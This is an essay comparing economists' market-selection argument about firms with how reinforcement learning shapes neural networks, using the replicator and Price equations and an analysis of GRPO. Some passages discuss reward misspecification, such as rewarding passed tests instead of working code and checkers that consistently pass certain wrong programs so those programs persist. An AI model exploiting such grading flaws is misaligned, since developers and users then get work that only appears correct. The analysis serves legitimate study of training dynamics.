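# Does training select neural networks the way markets select firms?

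## The selection argument about firms and its extension to trained networks

The selection argument in economics holds that one can predict how firms behave by supposing that they maximise profit, because profitable firms survive and grow while unprofitable ones shrink or close. Economists call this process market selection. The argument yields an as-if prediction, which supposes that an agent maximises something without claiming that the agent reasons that way. Training similarly shapes neural networks, the programs on which present AI systems run, by strengthening whatever scores well and weakening whatever scores badly. Can someone who knows that score, called the reward, use it to predict how a trained network behaves, as an economist uses profit to predict how a surviving firm behaves?

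It would be convenient if training selected networks the way markets select firms, because developers write the reward and can inspect it, whereas nobody can simply read off what a network will do from the very long list of numbers it consists of. Economists had a comparable difficulty with firms. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that, by the early 1960s, close study of how businesses actually decide had given profit maximisation little support. The selection argument offered a way to keep predicting that firms maximise profit without assuming that managers make decisions that way.

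### Alchian's travellers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by objecting that "maximise profit" cannot guide a firm's choices when the future is uncertain. Each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One investment may have a higher average return but a real chance of ruin, while another may have a lower average return and hardly any risk. The question of which one maximises profit has no answer until the results are in.

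Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to those results. As Alchian wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm also only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be mediocre.

Alchian showed how little the argument requires of firms with an example in which nobody has any foresight. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random without knowing what lies along it. Only one road has filling stations. An observer who knows which one can say with certainty that soon only the travellers on that road will still be moving. A bystander might well call those travellers wise, although they picked their road by chance. If petrol then becomes available on a different road instead, some of the travellers stranded there can start again, and the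 pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course.

The observer's prediction depends on knowing the condition for survival and on the travellers having scattered widely enough that some of them took the right road. If nobody had taken it, everyone would have stopped. Alchian distinguished the chance that somebody tries a type of behaviour from the chance that it survives once tried. How common the behaviour becomes depends on both, and behaviour with a high chance of surviving may still never be tried.

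Alchian used a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel to argue that a company could survive for a century by luck. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, on average. If the players left their games to their heirs, about a dozen games would still be going after a thousand years. Someone who came across one of these games without knowing that a million pairs had started could not tell whether it had lasted through luck or skill.

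The economist can predict mostly how a population of firms changes. Suppose real wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire denies adjusting his workforce to wages. They may all be telling the truth. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving. After a while, the average surviving firm uses less labour per unit of capital than the average firm did before, even if no firm has changed how it operates.

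In the fuller version of Alchian's argument, businessmen copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up or the usual accounting ratios, because he did not believe that they act at random. They copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes are improvements. Imitation corresponds to genetic heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

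Alchian was more doubtful about trial and error. For a firm to reach the best position this way, it must be able to compare each trial with the alternatives, and every step along the way must be an improvement. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to climb down. When conditions keep changing, the firm can't reliably compare trials either, because this year's result and last year's arose under different conditions. Alchian thought the evidence on whether economic life meets these requirements was "overwhelmingly unfavorable".

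### Friedman's stronger claim

Three years later Milton Friedman used the same mechanism to make a stronger claim. Businessmen do not solve the equations in economics textbooks, but Friedman did not think this counted against the textbooks. He argued that whatever determines a firm's behaviour, even habit or pure chance, the firm prospers and can expand when it happens to act as a rational, well-informed maximiser would, and loses resources when it does not. Natural selection in this sense "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximisation. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) treats this passage as the best-known statement of the view.

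Alchian and Friedman are often cited together, but Friedman's conclusion requires a further assumption. Suppose that three bakeries in a town earn 2, 4 and 5 thousand a month, and that the best-run bakery possible there would earn 10 thousand. Alchian's argument implies that the bakery earning 5 thousand will gain on the others, but gives no reason to expect one that earns 10 thousand. Friedman's conclusion, that survivors behave as if they were maximising profit, requires some firm to have found the best way of running a bakery, or something close to it. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that selection can work only on the kinds of behaviour already present, so no profit maximiser can win if no firm maximises profit.

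Later readers have mostly agreed about this difference. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, calls Alchian's version much milder, because in it selection produces only relative superiority, not the optimum. Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, notes that Alchian warned economists against overconfidence for this reason, whereas Friedman saw no obstacle. The selection story was only part of Friedman's case. He gave more weight to the hypothesis's long record of use without contradiction, though he admitted that such a record is hard to document. But the selection story is the part that caught on. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, calls it an informal "crutch" for theories that rest on optimisation and equilibrium.

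Friedman gave two other examples alongside the firm. The leaves of a tree lie as if each had calculated how to catch the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. *A Tale of Two Classics* attributes the leaves' arrangement to genetic evolution, the player's skill to individual learning, and the firm's behavior to cultural evolution. A network in training is more like the player than the firm, because it makes many attempts and each one alters it slightly, without rival networks being eliminated.

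### What Winter and Koopmans asked of the argument

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, wrote down a model of the selection process, which neither Alchian nor Friedman had done. He looked for the conditions under which selection would leave only firms that behave like maximisers. Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* gives a clear account of what Winter found.

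Selection takes time, so it can only act on behaviour that persists. If a firm prices well this year and badly the next, for no reason that carries over, the market cannot select for its pricing. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's daily actions from the rule that produces them, for instance "charge average cost plus 20 per cent". Prices can change every week while the rule stays the same. Later evolutionary economists called these rules routines and treated them as the inherited element in firms. Alchian's random travellers are a misleading, or at least incomplete, picture of firms in this respect, because they choose a road at random once and then stay on it. The prediction would fail if they chose again at every junction.

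Competition also has to be strong enough. The economist Stephen Enke had already limited the claim in 1951 to the long run and to firms in active competition, as opposed to isolated monopolies. Winter's model showed that selection can stop even when firms do compete. In the model, profitable firms reinvest and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that break even stay as they are. Once every remaining firm breaks even, selection stops, and some of those firms may follow rules that don't maximise profit.

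Suppose that at the current price of flour, a bakery makes the most profit by baking 100 loaves a day. One bakery calculates this carefully, and its neighbour bakes 100 because the founder always did. Their costs and takings are the same, so the one that calculates has no advantage in the market. If flour becomes more expensive and the best output falls to 80, the neighbour, still baking 100, earns less than the first. But it goes out of business only if the new price lasts long enough to use up its funds.

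Tokumaru reports two further difficulties. Poorly run firms can remain the most common type in an industry, however badly each one does, if new ones keep entering. Successful firms also change prices as they grow, for example by bidding up the cost of inputs, so a firm that was the most profitable when small may not be the most profitable once it is large. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may also outlast profit-maximisers by giving up some profit, provided that this hurts them more than it hurts the firm.

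Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* discusses simulations of competing organisations in which the population took a very long time to approach its steady state, and stronger strategies often never displaced weaker ones that had gained an early foothold. An economist who observes such an industry at one moment and assumes that selection is complete will misread it.

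Friedman's conclusion may still hold in some industries, depending on facts about the industry. Half a century later, Winter himself wrote that it had proved sensitive to several key assumptions that Friedman never mentioned. Surviving firms will look like maximisers if rules persist, something near the best rule is among those in use, competition is strong, and conditions stay stable for long enough.

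Tjalling Koopmans had drawn a blunter conclusion in 1957. He argued that if economists believe in profit maximisation because the market penalises departures from it, then "we should postulate that basis itself" and leave out the profit maximisation that it implies only in certain circumstances. He wanted economists to model the selection process and work out what follows from it. Blume and Easley later did this in a formal model and sided with Koopmans. Winter makes a similar point more gently, comparing profit maximisation to the assumption that a body falls as if in a vacuum. That assumption is a good approximation for a cannonball and a poor one for a feather, and a good theory ought to explain when the approximation can be used.

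The same advice applies to networks. Before treating a network as a reward maximiser, one should look at how training changes it.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions.

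Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text and comparing its prediction at each position with the word that actually follows. The error is measured by the loss: the higher the probability the model gave the actual word, the lower the loss. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss.

Take a toy model that has just read "The capital of France is" and knows only three continuations. It keeps a score for each and turns the scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to the score. At present Paris has 50 per cent, Lyon 30 and London 20. The text continues with "Paris". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word:

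$$L = -\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$$

In this toy example, calculus shows that each update should raise the score of the right word by one minus its probability and lower the score of every other word by its own probability, with both amounts multiplied by a chosen step size. With a step size of 1, the score for Paris rises by 0.5, while Lyon's falls by 0.3 and London's by 0.2. The new probabilities are about 68, 18 and 14 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.38. Real training uses many more, much smaller steps.

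A real network computes these scores rather than storing them in a list. It uses the same weights for many other sentences, so a training step that favours Paris here also slightly changes its answers elsewhere. Some of these changes improve the answers and others make them worse, and later steps on other text correct some of the damage.

In pretraining, the right answer is always available because the next word is in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model acts without being given a right answer, something grades the result, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. The grade is called the reward. In chess, it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For a language model, it may come from a program that checks an answer, or from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Training adjusts the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities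 it assigns to the possible answers or actions in each situation.

Suppose that a model, asked for 17 × 6, answers 102 one time in five and 92 the rest of the time. The developers sample ten answers, two of which are correct. A checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.2. A policy gradient method makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Here the correct answers are 0.8 above the average and the wrong ones 0.2 below. With one score per answer and a step size of 1, as in the Paris example, the probability of 102 rises from 20 per cent to about 26. Two more rounds raise it to roughly 34 and then 44 per cent, if the samples keep matching the probabilities.

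If all ten answers had been 92, each would have earned the average reward and the step would have changed nothing. A reward for the right answer has no effect on a model that never gives it, just as the filling stations in the Chicago example help no one if no traveller takes that road.

Alchian's doubts about trial and error apply only in part to training. Every trial is scored on a common scale, and developers can hold the data and the scoring rule fixed for as long as they like, so they can routinely make comparisons that a firm cannot make in a changing market. In that respect, a network is a better candidate for the selection argument than a firm. The grasshopper's problem remains, since gradient descent also moves in small steps and can settle where every small step would worsen the score, even though a better solution lies further away.

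### The argument extended to networks

*Learning From Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) compares learning machines with companies. Both adapt and try to optimise some reward under constraints, and in both cases whoever sets the task has trouble specifying exactly what they want. Neither an employer's contract nor a developer's reward function can cover every situation. LaCroix and Bengio use the comparison to predict that an optimiser facing explicit rules will tend to end up at the very edge of what the rules allow, and they take corporate lobbying for looser laws as strong evidence that companies are already there. Such edge solutions are mathematically guaranteed for linear problems, but they acknowledge that other problems can have their best solution well inside the limits. They conclude that broad principles interpreted by people may restrain companies better than a long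 list of exact rules.

LaCroix and Bengio's argument is weak on the present question because it starts by assuming what the selection argument is supposed to establish, that companies and learning machines optimise a reward. They list this as a similarity in their table, and their prediction about edges depends on it. They also say that they have not listed the differences between the two systems. Such differences could matter, because in Winter's work on firms the details of the process decided whether maximisers won.

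Three conditions from biology help to test the comparison. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that together they suffice for evolution by natural selection, in organisms or in anything else: individuals differ in their traits (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). Applied more widely, fitness is the rate at which a candidate's share grows relative to the average, whether the share is a firm's part of an industry's capital or the probability that a model gives to an answer.

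All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in the multiplication example. The model gave two different answers, one received more reward, and the changed probabilities carried over into the next round. But these conditions ensure only that the mix shifts towards what does better, not that it reaches the best possible mix or stays there if circumstances change. The same gap separates Alchian's argument from Friedman's, and the argument about networks needs additional premises to close it. The full argument is as follows.

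1. During training a network shows differing behaviour, or contains differing cognitive patterns (computations inside the model that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence in training), and some of this variety earns close to the highest reward available.
2. Whatever earns more reward, or a lower loss, gains share over whatever earns less.
3. A gain made in one step of training lasts into the following steps, because the weights carry it.
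4. The quantity that decides these gains is the same quantity that the person making the prediction has in mind.
5. The pressure is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to drive out behaviour that earns noticeably less than the best available.
6. The situations in which people use the network resemble those of its training in every respect that matters to its behaviour.
7. Therefore one can predict what the network will do in use by supposing that it maximises reward.

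Each premise can fail while the others hold. A model may never try the best strategy, as with the ten wrong answers. Training may stop while a poor habit is still common. The premise about the deciding quantity fails if a programmer means to reward working code, but the reward counts passed tests and someone predicts the model's behaviour from the programmer's intention. A prediction based on passed tests would be more accurate. The premise about the situations of use fails if conditions change after training, as if someone had moved the petrol to another road. Alchian's stranded travellers could then drive on, because they were still in their cars. Whether a network similarly retains the behaviours that lost out depends on what training does to them.

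Some predictions need fewer of the premises on the list than others. Suppose developers start to deduct reward for long answers, and someone forecasts that the answers will get shorter. This is the counterpart of Alchian's forecast about wages and labour. It requires that the model's answers vary in length, that shorter ones now earn more reward, that this advantage lasts, and that the new rule penalises length itself. It doesn't require that any answer be the best possible or that training run to completion. The counterpart of Friedman's claim is a forecast that the model will give whichever answer earns the most reward in a situation nobody has yet tested. This forecast needs every premise on the list.

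Even a sound forecast of that stronger kind would leave open how the network arrives at its answers. A model that reliably replies 102 may be multiplying, or it may have stored the answer to this one problem. The checking program rewards both equally, just as the market paid the same to the bakery that calculated its 100 loaves and to the one that baked them out of habit. The two models may give different answers when asked for 17 × 7.

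## The mathematics that market selection and training share

An industry whose firms reinvest their earnings follows an equation from evolutionary biology called the replicator equation. One method of reinforcement learning follows exactly the same equation if the model keeps a separate score for each answer. The methods that developers normally use follow a distorted version, in which a rare but successful answer spreads much more slowly than a small but profitable firm.

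### Firms that reinvest their returns

Suppose that every firm in an industry puts all its returns back into its own business, and that no capital comes in from outside. A firm that starts the year with capital $k_i$ ends it with $g_i k_i$, where $g_i$ is its growth factor, for instance 1.1 for a firm that earns 10 per cent. If $s_i$ is the firm's share of all the capital in the industry, the industry as a whole grows by the average factor

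$$\bar g = \sum_j s_j g_j$$

in which large firms count for more than small ones. The firm's new share is its new capital divided by the industry's new capital:

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i g_i}{\bar g}, \qquad s_i' - s_i = \frac{s_i\,(g_i - \bar g)}{\bar g}$$

A firm gains share if its growth factor is above the average and loses share if it is below. Over very short periods $\bar g$ is close to 1, so dividing by it makes hardly any difference, and the rule becomes

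$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $f_i$ is the firm's growth rate and $\bar f$ the average growth rate. This is the replicator equation.

Take three bakeries that hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the capital in their town and have growth factors of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The average factor is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.09. After a year the shares are 0.5/1.09, 0.33/1.09 and 0.26/1.09, or about 0.459, 0.303 and 0.239.

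The second bakery gains share only in that first year, when its factor of 1.1 is just above the average. By the second year the third bakery has grown enough to lift the average to 1.102, so the second bakery starts to lose share even though it still grows by 10 per cent a year. After ten years the shares are about 12, 19 and 68 per cent.

A firm's size has no effect on how fast it gains on its rivals. The third bakery's capital grows by 30 per cent a year relative to the first's, and would do so even if its share were 1 per cent. Training often lacks this property.

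### How fast the average improves

A more general equation, which George Price published in 1970, tracks the average of any trait in a changing population. Let $x_i$ be the trait of firm $i$, such as the labour it uses per unit of capital, and let $w_i = g_i/\bar g$ be its growth relative to the average. Then

$$\Delta \bar x = \mathrm{Cov}(w, x) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta x)$$

The first term is the change that selection causes by altering the firms' shares. Its covariance is positive when firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The second term is the average change in the trait within firms, with faster-growing firms weighted more heavily. Alchian's forecast about wages and labour used only the first term, because in his example no firm changed how it operated.

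The trait can also be the growth factor itself. The covariance of $g/\bar g$ with $g$ is the variance of $g$ divided by its mean, so if no firm changes, the average growth factor rises by

$$\Delta \bar g = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\bar g}$$

For the bakeries, the variance is 0.0129, and dividing it by the average of 1.09 gives about 0.012, which is the rise from 1.09 to 1.102. The average rises quickly when the firms differ a lot, and it would not rise if the three bakeries were identical. The second term can outweigh this gain. If ageing ovens took 0.02 off every bakery's growth factor during the year, the average would fall by about 0.008, even though the better bakeries were gaining market share from the worse ones.

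### The same calculation for a model's answers

For a model that is learning by reinforcement, the shares are the probabilities it gives to its possible answers. Let the model keep a score $z_i$ for each answer and turn the scores into probabilities as the toy model did with Paris, Lyon and London:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This conversion is the softmax function, and a policy that uses it is a softmax policy. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, the model's average reward is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. A policy gradient method changes each score in proportion to that score's effect on this average.

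A small increase in the score of answer $i$ raises its own probability at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other probability at the rate $p_i p_j$. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This looks like the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but it gives the change in a score, and the replicator equation gives the change in a share. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the same expression and point out the mismatch. To get the change in a probability, one has to pass through the softmax again:

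$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{dz_i}{dt} - \sum_j p_j \frac{dz_j}{dt}\right)$$

If each score rose at a rate equal to its answer's reward, the bracket would be $r_i - \bar r$ and this would be the replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, the score instead rises at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, so the answer's probability appears both outside and inside the bracket.

Training holds back a rare answer in two ways. A model that gives an answer 1 per cent of the time is rewarded for it only 1 per cent of the time, so training seldom raises that answer's score. And because the softmax works in proportions, a given increase in the score adds much less to a probability of 1 per cent than to one of 50 per cent. Only the second effect applies to a small firm. A given growth rate adds little to its small capital, but all of that capital earns a return every year.

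The natural gradient removes the extra factor. An ordinary gradient step makes the change to the scores that brings the greatest improvement among all changes of a given size. A natural gradient step does the same but measures size by how much the probabilities change, using a quantity from statistics called Fisher information. When each answer has a separate score, the step adds the step size times the answer's reward to that score. The probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly.

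This also holds for steps of ordinary size. Adding $r_i$ to an answer's score multiplies its weight in the softmax by $e^{r_i}$, just as a year's trading multiplies a firm's capital by its growth factor. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) equates the natural gradient update with multiplicative weights, an older learning rule of this kind, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this kind of update matches a standard discrete-time version of the replicator equation.

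The bakery example therefore also applies to a model's answers. Suppose a model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 0.095 and 0.262, the natural logarithms of the bakeries' growth factors. One natural gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.459, 0.303 and 0.239, the same as the bakeries' shares after a year. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 changes them to about 0.486, 0.305 and 0.210, so the best answer gains one percentage point instead of nearly four.

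### A right answer at 1 per cent

The replicator equation and the ordinary gradient differ most for rare answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and a wrong answer otherwise, with rewards of 1 and 0. Then $p$ grows at the rate $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation and $2p^2(1-p)^2$ under the ordinary gradient. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the second formula, multiplied by the gap between the two rewards, for an agent that learns whether to cooperate or defect.

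When the right answer's probability $p$ is 1 per cent, it grows at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation and 0.000196 under the ordinary gradient, which is about fifty times slower. With a step size of 1, the probability takes 4.6 units of time to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent under the replicator equation, and 54 under the ordinary gradient.

The ratio of fifty means little by itself because developers can choose a larger step size, but no single step size removes the distortion. Doubling the ordinary gradient's step size makes the two rates agree at 50 per cent, but still leaves the ordinary gradient about 25 times slower at 1 per cent. The market equivalent would be small firms earning a lower return on every pound of capital just because they were small.

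With more than two answers, a good answer can even become rarer relative to a worse one. Suppose a model gives a useless answer with reward 0 in 69 per cent of cases, a decent answer with reward 0.9 in 30 per cent, and the best answer, with reward 1, in 1 per cent. Under the replicator equation, the best answer has a higher proportional growth rate than the decent one from the start, but under the ordinary gradient the decent answer's rate is initially about three times the best answer's, because the model gives the decent answer thirty times as often. If training stopped at that stage, the model would mostly give the decent answer, and assuming that it maximises reward would lead to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

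If training goes on long enough, the best answer still comes to dominate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for a slightly more general case, a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how much weight to give each. They show that when training follows the ordinary gradient, in the limit of very small steps, the weight on every policy with less than the highest average training reward tends to zero. This gives Friedman's conclusion for this model, but it relies on an assumption missing from Friedman's argument, that the best policy is already in the mix.

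Their second result, amplification, concerns policies that tie for the highest reward. If one of two such policies starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows throughout. The proof uses the reciprocal of each policy's unnormalised weight, $v_i = e^{-z_i}$. For two policies with equal rewards, the difference between these reciprocals never changes. Both reciprocals shrink, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller grows.

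Suppose that a model gives two equally rewarded right answers with probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, and a wrong answer with a probability of 60 per cent. Under the replicator equation the right answers keep their ratio of three to one, so when the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, they have risen to about 74 and 25 per cent. Under the ordinary gradient they are at about 95 and 4 per cent by then. Someone who knew only the rewards could predict that the wrong answer would disappear, but would need to know the starting probabilities to predict which right answer the model gives. The same is true of two policies that earn equal rewards in training but behave differently elsewhere, a possibility that Barzdukas and colleagues also tested on language models.

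### Answers that share weights

These derivations treat each score as a separate number that training can move without touching the others. In a real network, where answers share weights, the score of answer $i$ changes under gradient descent at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \sum_j K_{ij}\,p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

where $K_{ij}$ measures how far the scores of answers $i$ and $j$ depend on the same weights in the same way. In the toy model $K_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same answer and 0 otherwise. In a network nearly all these numbers can differ from zero, and they change as the weights change.

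In the earlier example, the model answers 102 to 17 × 6 one time in five, and the reward raises the score for 102 by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the model sometimes writes "one hundred and two", and the two scores overlap with $K$ = 0.5, the same step raises the score for the written form by 0.08, even if the checking program rejects it. The replicator equation does not include such transfers. In a market, they would mean that a bakery's profits also added to the capital of every other bakery that resembled it.

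The overlap can also help an answer at 1 per cent, which may rise quickly because it shares network weights with a common answer that earns high rewards. The fifty-fold slowdown is therefore a property of the toy model and does not measure real training. The concentration theorem does not carry over either, because it assumes that the component policies stay fixed while their mixture weights change.

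The natural gradient gives the replicator equation when each answer has its own score, but a similar difficulty arises in a large network, where the Fisher information for all the weights forms an enormous table. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* uses the natural gradient for the step from scores to probabilities and the ordinary gradient for the step from weights to scores. This removes the extra factor $p_j$ from the equation above, but the overlaps between answers remain.

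In real networks, small steps along the true gradient still raise the average reward on the training tasks, even when different answers depend on the same weights. How much a particular answer gains depends on its reward, how often the model already gives it, and what else uses the same weights. An economist using the replicator equation needs only each firm's fitness, which corresponds to reward, and its current market share.

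### Scoring answers against their group

Much current training of language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this type as the default for reinforcement learning on language models. Like the method in the multiplication example, GRPO samples several answers to one question and compares each reward with the group's average. Its usual form also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

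With two right answers out of ten, the standard deviation is 0.4, so dividing by it makes a right answer count as +2 instead of +0.8, and a wrong one as −0.5 instead of −0.2. When one answer in a hundred is right, it counts as almost +10. Older methods often trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a question, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Subtracting the average does not turn the answers into real competitors. Gao and colleagues explain that as long as each answer's reward depends on that answer alone, the subtraction only makes the update less noisy and leaves its expected direction unchanged. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) similarly finds that with large groups, GRPO moves in the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient on each question, apart from the division by the standard deviation.

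GRPO's effect changes when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as when developers add a bonus for differing from them. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO then trains the model to make each answer score higher than the others, and penalises an answer for raising the others' rewards. With two answers per question, both get the same bonus for being different, so it cancels out when GRPO compares them.

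In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how GRPO changes the probabilities of a model's answers when a checker marks each one right or wrong. They sort the possible answers to a question into a limited number of recurring approaches, some right and some wrong, and give each approach its own score. They find that with a perfect checker, very small training steps and large groups of sampled answers, GRPO amounts to "pure selection" of the replicator type.

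GRPO, too, only partly resembles the replicator equation. It keeps the ordinary gradient's extra dependence on how common an answer is, and dividing by the standard deviation offsets only part of that dependence. The table compares the three rules for one right and one wrong answer, each with its own score, and a step size of 1.

| Rule | Growth rate of the right answer | Rate at 1% | Rate at 50% | Time from 1% to 50% |
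|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, natural gradient | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary gradient | $2p^2(1-p)^2$ | 0.0002 | 0.125 | 54 |
| GRPO with large groups and a perfect checker | $2[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 9.8 |

GRPO loses much of its gain when groups are small. If the model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of groups of eight answers will not contain it. Such a group changes nothing, like the ten wrong answers to 17 × 6. When one right answer appears in a group, it counts as about +2.6, far less than the +10 it would get in a very large group. Averaged over many groups, the rate at 1 per cent is about 0.0005, a quarter of the figure in the table.

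Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of small groups to genetic drift, the chance fluctuation of gene frequencies in a small population. The typical size of this randomness is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. An approach can lose probability because of a few unlucky samples, somewhat as a sound firm can fail after a run of bad luck.

Their model also reproduces the amplification that Barzdukas and colleagues found. Among several right approaches, the one most common at the start eventually takes over. The wrong approaches become more equal in frequency as they grow rarer, because the most common wrong one is penalized the most.

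GRPO gives the exact replicator equation if it includes a penalty for moving the probabilities away from their current values. Developers more often penalise distance from a fixed reference model, usually the one they started with. Training then settles on a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference model, so some wrong answers remain and the reward stays below its maximum however long it continues.

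### When the checker makes mistakes

Real checkers pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Rad and colleagues summarise such errors in one number:

$$J = \text{share of right answers that pass} - \text{share of wrong answers that pass}$$

$J$ is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that scores answers at random. In the model, right answers take over when $J$ is positive, wrong answers take over when it is negative, and the probabilities only drift when it is zero. If a checker makes many errors but $J$ is still positive, right answers still take over, but more slowly.

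To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion weights, to write Python programs. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per question. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Solved after training |
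|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction at zero, since even a slightly misleading checker nearly wiped out the model's ability to solve the problems. It gives weaker support to the claim about fate because the runs stopped while the noisier settings were still well behind. Rad and colleagues do not claim to know where the curves would have ended.

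In the two rows with $J$ = 0.3, failing right programs did less harm than passing wrong ones, so $J$ alone does not determine the harm. Rad and colleagues connect this result with their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas imply the opposite, that progress is faster when no right answer fails. The early stage explains the result better. When about 87 per cent of the programs are wrong, a checker that passes no wrong programs gives few rewards, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.19. For the checker that passes wrong programs, it is about 0.44. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the first checker produces steps more than twice as large.

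A more serious limit is that the verdicts were flipped independently of each other, whereas a real test suite tends to make the same mistake every time. If a certain kind of wrong program always passes, it gets the same reward as a correct one, and selection does not remove it, even if $J$ is close to 1 over all programs. Rad and colleagues mention that AI-written checks may have such systematic biases, but their experiments used random errors, so their encouraging result offers little reassurance about checkers that consistently miss the same mistakes.

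### From a population to one set of weights

So far, the population has consisted of answers, or ways of answering, within one model's policy. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) instead starts with a population of complete parameter settings, each a possible version of the model, and asks how the average setting changes as better versions become more common.

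For a single parameter $\theta$, the first term of the Price equation is the covariance between relative fitness and $\theta$. A covariance always equals a slope times a variance, so

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \text{(slope of fitness on } \theta) \times \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

With many parameters the variance becomes a matrix $M$ of variances and covariances, and the slopes become a list $f$. Frank adds a bias term $b$, for changes within the versions themselves, and a noise term $\xi$:

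$$\Delta\bar\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

He calls this the force-metric-bias law. The force $f$ is the direction in which performance improves, and the metric $M$ determines how far the parameters move in each direction for a given force.

As the population narrows until every version is nearly the same, the slope of fitness across the population becomes the gradient of performance at a single point. Gradient descent uses this same quantity with the opposite sign. Frank can then fit familiar training methods into the formula. Plain gradient descent has a constant metric, the step size. Newton's method adjusts its steps to the curvature of the error. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, belongs to the bias term. Adam, a widely used method, combines momentum with a metric estimated from past gradients.

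$M$ stands for something different in the limit. Suppose that relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of $\theta$ and the variance is 0.04. Selection moves the average by 0.02, just as a gradient step of size 0.04 would. If the variance shrinks to 0.0004, selection moves the average by only 0.0002. If there is no variance, as in a town with three identical bakeries, selection doesn't move the average. A single network has no variance in this sense, but gradient descent still moves it because a programmer has chosen the step size. Frank acknowledges that other features of the geometry replace the covariances in the limit, but this replacement removes the differences among candidates that drive selection in a market.

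Frank also says that the law is, at this point, "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". The Price equation follows from the definition of an average. It defines relative fitness as a type's new share divided by its old share, so it can't fail to fit the data. It would hold for the three bakeries whether the third had grown because its bread was better, because it received a subsidy, or because its owner won the lottery. The covariance would be the same in all three cases, but only better bread or a subsidy would give us any reason to expect the growth to continue, and only in the first case would the growth reflect the quality of the bread.

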